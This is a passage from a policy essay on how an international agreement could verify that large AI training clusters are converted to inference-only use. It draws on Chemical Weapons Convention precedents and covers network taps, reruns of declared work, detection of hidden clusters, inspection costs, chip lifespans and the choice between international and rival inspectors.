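The design would also use simple optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, to let the company confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors and let the inspectors confirm that the hashes are correct. Neither side would have to trust a processor the other supplied.

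Taps at the edge of a cluster record what enters and leaves, so they can't directly show what the chips do in between. Inspectors must also physically check that the cluster has no other connection. Cankaya and colleagues add that some hidden information could still leave in ordinary-looking answers, which they consider the biggest unsolved problem in their design. Nobody had built the device when they published the design in June 2026. They estimated that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

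Baker and colleagues also suggest taps inside the cluster. At a converted cluster, these would be most useful between the pods, where training needs far more traffic than inference. Tapping every link between individual chips would be harder, because manufacturers would have to redesign some of the surrounding hardware. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists other open questions, including whether the light signal would stay strong enough after splitting and whether factories could make enough taps. It recommends starting with a demonstration on a system that does only inference, which is all a converted cluster would be allowed to do.

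### Rerunning samples of declared work

Traffic records show what went into a cluster and what came out. To confirm that an approved model produced the answers, inspectors could have some of the work run again. The company would hand over a stored request, the model and all the settings it used, including the random numbers that help a model choose its words. A data centre that both sides trust would repeat the calculation and compare the results.

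Rerunning the answers would take little computing. For 3,200 answers of 1,000 tokens each, a model with one trillion parameters needs about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which sixteen H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform in about 17 minutes.

Getting an exact match is harder. Chips round numbers, so doing the same calculations in a different order can slightly change the result, and a rerun may produce different words even if no one has cheated. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues note that the same hardware and software can already give identical results under fixed conditions, and that in April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that does this in a large commercial model with little loss of speed.

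The trusted data centre is a bigger obstacle, because it would hold some of the company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting side would supply and operate the machines, while the company's side would control everything that left the building. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that both sides bring machines they trust, run the same work on them and compare the results. Cankaya published this working draft partly to invite criticism.

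The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot with network taps on a rack of H200s, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot uses DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers when a rerun doesn't match exactly. If it succeeds, it would show that the parts work together on one rack, but not that they would work on a cluster of 100,000 chips.

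Even a perfect rerun proves only that the declared work took place, so inspectors would still need the other methods to look for undeclared work.

### How ready the methods are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design and introduce many of these methods. They assumed strong political support and said they had low confidence in most of their estimates.

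| Method | What it can detect | Access inspectors need | Existing chips? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Missing or extra chips | Entry to the halls | Yes | Under 1 year |
| Seals and tamper-evident cases | Opened equipment | Entry to the halls and contact with the chips | Some versions | 1 to 5 years |
| Cameras and monitored exits | Moved chips, reconnected pods | Cameras near the chips | Yes | Under 2 years |
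| Power sensors | Training in place of approved work | Sensors on power cables, and brief supervised access to approved work | Yes | 1 to 3 years; tested on a single chip |
| Network taps | Undeclared traffic, false records | Every outside cable, and samples of stored data | Yes, at the cluster's edge | Designs exist; a pilot is under construction |
| Rerunning work | Work that differs from the declaration | Models, code and user requests, inside a trusted data centre | Yes | 1 to 5 years, or up to 6 for the trusted data centre |

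If governments converted a cluster in 2027, they could count the chips and install cameras fairly quickly. To check the computing itself, they would have to rely on isolated pods and resident inspectors while engineers developed the remaining technology. Scher and Thiergart point out that access can often make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read all the code running on the chips doesn't need a sophisticated sensor, but few companies or governments would want to give a foreign inspector that much access.

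The chips could also keep records of their own work. These records would be more precise than measurements from outside, but Ansari says secure meters inside chips still need research. Baker and colleagues are wary of relying on existing chips, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of major manufacturers. Owners usually can't fix such flaws without replacing the chip.

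### Trade secrets and users' privacy

Under the CWC's managed access rules, in Part X of the Verification Annex, the host of a challenge inspection can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computer systems. The host can also limit sample analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. An inspector can then learn that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning the recipe for the product inside.

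Logging off the computers would defeat an inspection of an AI cluster, because the company's secrets are its models and code, which inspectors need to check. The closest equivalent to the CWC's limit on sample analysis is a program that examines the secret material and reports only an agreed result, such as whether an approved model produced a certain answer.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a demonstration of this idea by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic. It showed how both sides could inspect the code that would carry out a check. Lawfare argues that using code protects secrets better than using a human inspector, who may remember things unrelated to the inspection. But if the program reports a mismatch, people will probably have to investigate, and the company will have to negotiate how much they may see.

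Companies would also worry that inspection equipment could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that all countries use the same simple, openly published designs and take apart randomly chosen devices to look for hidden parts. Companies could keep the devices off the internet and limit how much data they send out. These precautions would be slow and expensive, since precise readings might require a sensor for every chip.

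Traffic records would also affect users' privacy, because they would contain users' questions to the model, including medical and legal ones. The company would have to keep these records for as long as inspectors might ask for them, so a service that promises to delete conversations could not delete them during that time. A shorter storage period would protect users better but limit how far back inspectors could check. Encryption would reduce the risk of theft, and most of the checks could run without anyone reading the requests. Converted chemical plants have no similar problem, because records of paint production reveal very little about the people who buy the paint.

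### Finding undeclared clusters

All of these checks would miss a cluster that a government had hidden, as Syria hid some of its weapons sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how well governments could find hidden clusters. Satellite images work best for large ones, whose cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. In a test they cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. The time in the last column assumes H100s at 40 per cent utilisation:

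| H100s or equivalent | Power use | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning; the chips fit in a shipping container | 9.5 months |

A cluster far too small for satellites to detect reliably could therefore break the draft agreement's limit within weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten also think nobody could completely rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner worked hard to hide it.

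Electricity records have a similar limit. A power company can easily see a constant load of 10 megawatts, but factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can also draw that much constantly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

Sales records may be more useful than either. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China, without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many more, which would still leave about a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as in the hypothetical cluster. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch AI had located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the chips.

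New chips are much easier to track, because a handful of companies make the most important parts. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the factory rather than search for secret data centres. If governments could track every new chip, a hidden cluster could not grow or replace its failed parts, and it would fall further behind each year.

People working on a secret project may also reveal it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them could have reported a violation. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews without any new technology. But these methods will become less reliable as AI does more of the research and secret projects need fewer people.

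### Challenge inspections

When such clues point to a particular building, inspectors have to visit it. The CWC provides for this through challenge inspections. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country. It must grant access to the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival, though it can use managed access to protect secrets. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

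These times would be too long for AI. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 70 hours and erase its records while the inspectors waited. Removing the chips would be harder, since the CWC lets inspectors monitor vehicles leaving the site during the wait. An AI agreement should therefore treat an undeclared cluster as a violation even if no one can prove what it was doing. Inspectors could establish this more easily than a chemical violation because, as Scher and colleagues note, a data centre is easy to recognise from the inside.

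Fast inspections help only if governments request them, and no CWC member had requested one by late 2025. This is probably partly because the requesting government has to accuse another state, may have to reveal intelligence, and will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

An AI agreement could avoid the accusation by making some visits automatic. Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting sites with unusually high power use, and note that governments can share electricity data more readily than most intelligence. The number of visits would depend heavily on the power threshold. At the OPCW's 2024 pace of 200 industry inspections a year, visiting every known data centre above 10 megawatts would take between two and seven years, and visiting all those above 0.1 megawatts would take at least 50.

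## Who would approve, pay for and inspect converted clusters

Most of the chemical plants that states converted had little civilian value. Britain's had long been disused, and Russia's state-controlled plants attracted few investors. Large AI clusters are mostly private. ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?* reports that companies own most of the computing power in a study of 500 AI supercomputers. Many clusters are also new and could earn a lot from inference alone.

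### What owners would gain

In *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026), the newsletter writer Chris Zeoli estimates that an H100 bought in 2023 cost $40,000, including its share of the servers, network and storage. Running it costs about $0.40 an hour. Renting it out for 70 per cent of the year at $2.35 an hour, a recent price for one-year contracts, brings in about $12,000 a year after running costs. The hypothetical cluster of 100,000 H100s would bring in about $1.2 billion a year, 60 times the yearly loss that Russia expected from destroying 16 plants.

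A converted cluster would probably earn less than that. Customers pay these rents for chips that can also train models, and chips have been scarce. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025, before demand pushed the price up. A ban on frontier training would free many chips for inference and lower the price. But even at $1 an hour, the cluster would earn about $370 million a year more than it cost to run.

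In a less favourable calculation in Fortune (2026), an H100 loses more than $4,400 in its fourth year. That figure includes the purchase price and the cost of capital, which matter to someone deciding whether to buy a chip. An owner choosing between converting a cluster and scrapping it has already spent that money, and is better off keeping each chip as long as it rents for more than it costs to run.

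Governments would also have a financial reason to prefer conversion. Scher and colleagues note that the US government must compensate owners when it takes private property for public purposes, which could cost billions of dollars for a single large cluster.

The income would also give owners a reason to obey the rules, since a company caught training a banned model could lose that income. The risk of losing it might deter a company, but probably not a government that expected more powerful AI to give it a decisive military advantage.

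The same income would keep the cluster ready for training. A converted chemical plant becomes harder to use for weapons whether it fails commercially, because its equipment decays and its staff leave, or succeeds, because it fills up with machinery for making paint or plastic bottles. But the owner of a profitable cluster repairs the chips, keeps the engineers and eventually buys faster hardware, all of which would help with a banned training run. Other governments therefore have to rely more on inspection when conversion works well for the owner.

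### What inspection would cost

If an AI agreement copied the CWC's cost rule, a government would pay for inspecting a cluster and could use its own laws to recover the cost from the owner.

The cluster would cost an estimated $5.4 billion to build. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $14 billion goes on things other than computing hardware, such as the building, land and electrical equipment. If each H100 needs 1 kilowatt, as Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply, the cluster's 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts and the site costs $1.4 billion. At Zeoli's figure of $40,000 each, the chips add $4 billion.

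The best precedent for staffing is the missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where 30 American inspectors lived for 13 years under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 essay from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes that arrangement. It also gives the pay of inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

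| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | 30, as at Votkinsk, at $130,000 each, the top of the OPCW and IAEA range | $3.9 million |
| Travel, housing, training and head office | The same amount again; a guess | $3.9 million |
| AI specialists | Five at $500,000, the low end of pay for senior engineers in frontier AI | $2.5 million |
| Power sensors | $500 per chip, replaced every five years; a guess | $10 million |
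| Cameras, network taps, data storage and a trusted data centre | $50 million, replaced every five years; a guess | $10 million |
| Total | | About $30 million |

Thirty people could keep five or six on duty at any hour. Their workload looks manageable, because most chip faults need only a restart. Zeoli cites a research cluster whose operators physically replaced 0.82 per cent of its H100s a year. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster would need about two chips replaced a day.

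Inspection would cost about 0.6 per cent of the construction cost per year, or nearly 6 per cent over ten years. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model, based on a 100-megawatt data centre with H100s, put the cost of owning and running a data centre at $10.8 million per megawatt a year, and inspection would add about 3 per cent to that. The equipment prices are the weakest part of the estimate, since most of the devices are still designs or prototypes. If the devices cost five times as much, the yearly cost of inspection would rise to $110 million, or about 2 per cent of the construction cost, which an owner could still afford at recent rents.

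Finding the inspectors would be harder. The OPCW has only about 100, and three or four clusters of this size would need as many. AI companies also pay senior engineers up to $3 million a year. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that the OPCW already loses expertise because it limits staff to seven years.

Most sites would therefore need smaller teams. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, as Scher and colleagues note. Placing two at every data centre above 10 megawatts would require between 670 and 2,650 inspectors worldwide. Two people can't cover every hour of the week, so the plan would depend on the monitoring equipment working.

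Scher and colleagues would fund their proposed organisation through contributions from the members of its Executive Council, which at first would be only the United States and China. This would spare smaller countries the expense, but either power could weaken inspections everywhere by withholding money. Charging the owner through its government seems better, provided the money is due in advance. The OPCW's trouble with unpaid bills shows the risk of collecting payment afterwards.

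The inspection fee should also cover the full cost. The OPCW sets its daily charge by dividing an inspector's annual salary by 365, so billing for a resident inspector who worked 220 days a year would recover only about 60 per cent of their salary.

### Ten years of inspection and the life of a chip

Few AI chips stay in use for ten years, the CWC's inspection period for a converted plant, though people disagree about how long they last. Fortune reports that large technology companies write them off over about five or six years, and quotes an estimate that they lose their economic value in about three. Zeoli points out that cloud companies retired several older Nvidia chips only after seven to nine years, when the chips still worked. Rajgopal (2026) warns in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that an old chip that still works may not have been a good investment.

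If the hypothetical company replaced its chips every three years, it would be using its fourth set by the end of the ten years. The cluster that inspectors had certified as converted would no longer exist. Each upgrade would also have shortened the reactivation time, whereas a chemical plant gradually loses its weapons expertise as staff retire.

Where the legal duties attach therefore matters more for a cluster than for a chemical plant:

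| Duties attach to | What they would cover | How an owner could escape them |
|---|---|---|
| The chips | Chips that move or change hands | Buy new chips |
| The building | New chips on the same site | Move the chips elsewhere |
| The operator | Staff, software and model weights | Sell the cluster or set up another company |

Each has a gap that the others can fill, so an agreement would need all three. The main duty should probably attach to the building, because its power supply and cooling outlast several sets of chips and are hard to move. Inspectors would need to know its layout. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a data centre's design, as the IAEA does for nuclear facilities, to make sure it has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

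Each chip would also need its own record from the factory to its destruction. The draft by Scher and colleagues treats broken and surplus chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. It should be possible to track resold chips, because few buyers can use them in large numbers. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that a buyer also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise.

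The operator would have to declare its other data centres and tell inspectors before selling the cluster. The buyer would take over the duties at the site, and the seller would stay responsible for any copies of the models it kept.

A fixed end date makes little sense for any of these duties. Inspections should continue until the ban ends or the site no longer has enough chips to matter. They shouldn't stop at the end of a chip's "frontier lifespan", which Epoch AI measures from the chip's release to the last time it was used to train one of the ten largest models. The draft's training limit is far below the frontier, and a large cluster of older A100s could still reach it within a day.

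Owners would probably care more about permission to upgrade than about the length of inspections. In Epoch AI's model, a 1-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven. The difference, $6 million per megawatt, is 20 times the inspection budget above. An owner who planned to replace chips often would be spending that money to stay competitive, and being refused permission would leave it with slower chips than its rivals. Scher and colleagues would let their Council cap the world's production of AI chips at a level that allows for replacements and modest growth. A cap on each converted site's computing power would also let owners buy more efficient chips.

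### Who should approve a conversion

Under the CWC, a single objection can delay a conversion for up to 90 days. If the hypothetical cluster had to stay switched off that long, its owner would lose about $300 million at recent rents, about what ten years of inspection would cost. The rival state would spend almost nothing to object, and it could gain much more commercially from the delay than the countries that judged Russia's plans for making paint and bleach.

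Still, rival states should have a say. They have the strongest reason to look for flaws in a conversion plan, and the agreement won't last if they think the other side is only pretending to convert its clusters. An agreement could require a state that objects to identify a technical problem, such as a network connection that the plan leaves out. Letting isolated pods keep running while the objection is resolved would also reduce the owner's losses from the delay.

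If the objection stood after 90 days, someone would have to decide. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto the technical body's decision. In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues warn that consensus rules can lead to gridlock. They give the example of Russia, which has obstructed updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. The OPCW's Council avoids this by deciding most questions with a two-thirds majority.

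The United States and China might refuse to join without a veto. Each could have a veto over the general criteria for conversion, but not over individual clusters. Each could then block criteria it considered unsafe without being able to single out a competitor.

A joint international AI project would complicate approval further. The Lawfare article *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) discusses a proposal to allow superintelligence research only in a secure international laboratory. The laboratory's members would need proof that nobody outside was doing the same work, so they would have good reason to be strict about converted clusters.

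They would also have bad reasons to refuse conversions. A converted cluster might sell AI services that compete with the project's own models, and a company that couldn't convert its cluster might have to sell its chips to the project cheaply. Inspection reports could also reveal a competitor's methods, and a government in the project might be too lenient towards its own country's companies outside the project. The OPCW has a mild version of this problem, since its Council reserves seats for countries with large chemical industries, but those countries had no joint chemical weapons programme that could profit from refusals.

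The project's members probably could not judge their competitors fairly on their own. They could help write the criteria, while a separate technical staff assessed each cluster and published its reasons. The project's employees should not see the owner's models or code, and states with a direct commercial interest should not vote. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI capabilities to change substantially every 6 to 24 months, so the criteria would need frequent revision, and each revision would be another chance to bias them.

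### Treaty inspectors or rival inspectors

The two powers could inspect each other's clusters, as the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile factories, or leave the work to an organisation like the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties agreed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties used their own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties.

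These figures show what governments chose, but not what worked best, and even the larger treaties relied on institutions less than half the time. Larger treaties do have a practical reason to rely on them more often, because two countries can arrange to inspect each other, while dozens would need a huge number of separate arrangements. A shared inspection staff can also visit clusters in countries with no particular rival, and its findings may be harder for other governments to dismiss as political.

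A shared organisation would also suit private owners. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) suggests that data centre operators could file confidential lists of their chips, servers and network equipment with a central authority. A company would presumably rather give such a list to international staff than to a rival government. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out for now because no such authority exists.

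The main advantage of rival inspectors is that each government trusts its own people and doesn't have to wonder whether an international official missed something or came under pressure to keep quiet. But Scher and colleagues explain that the American inspectors at Votkinsk watched the gate and could scan vehicles, but could not enter the factory. Votkinsk is therefore a weaker precedent than it looks, because inspectors at a converted cluster would have to work next to the chips, where they could also spy on the company or sabotage its equipment.

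Inspections between rivals can also end when relations worsen. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States then revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could send inspectors to check. Such a gap would be worse at an AI cluster, because inspectors could not later determine what the cluster had done during the missing months.

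An international organisation can't force powerful states to comply either. Wasil describes how an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme and the IAEA then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. The sanctions and the 2015 nuclear deal that followed depended on the major powers, and the deal weakened after the United States left it in 2018. After the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights, Russia blocked tougher action in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States concluded that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, but the OPCW opened no official investigation.

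These cases are a stronger argument against relying on an organisation for enforcement than against using its inspectors. In Iran and Syria, the inspectors established important facts, and governments then disagreed about what to do. Rival inspectors would have faced the same disagreement, and other countries would have found them less credible.

A permanent international staff seems the better choice for converted clusters, as long as the main rivals can check its work. Each team could include American and Chinese nationals, and both governments could receive the monitoring data at the same time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new organisation modelled on the OPCW that would rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring, with unusual readings automatically triggering inspections. Both governments would keep using their satellites and other intelligence to find undeclared sites.

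Such an organisation might have one means of pressure that the OPCW lacks, because owners need new chips every few years. Belfield proposes that countries without certified AI rules should be barred from importing advanced chips. Denying replacements to an owner who obstructed inspectors would gradually weaken the cluster. This would work best on countries that import all their chips, and much less well on the United States, whose companies design most of them, or on China, which is building its own supply.
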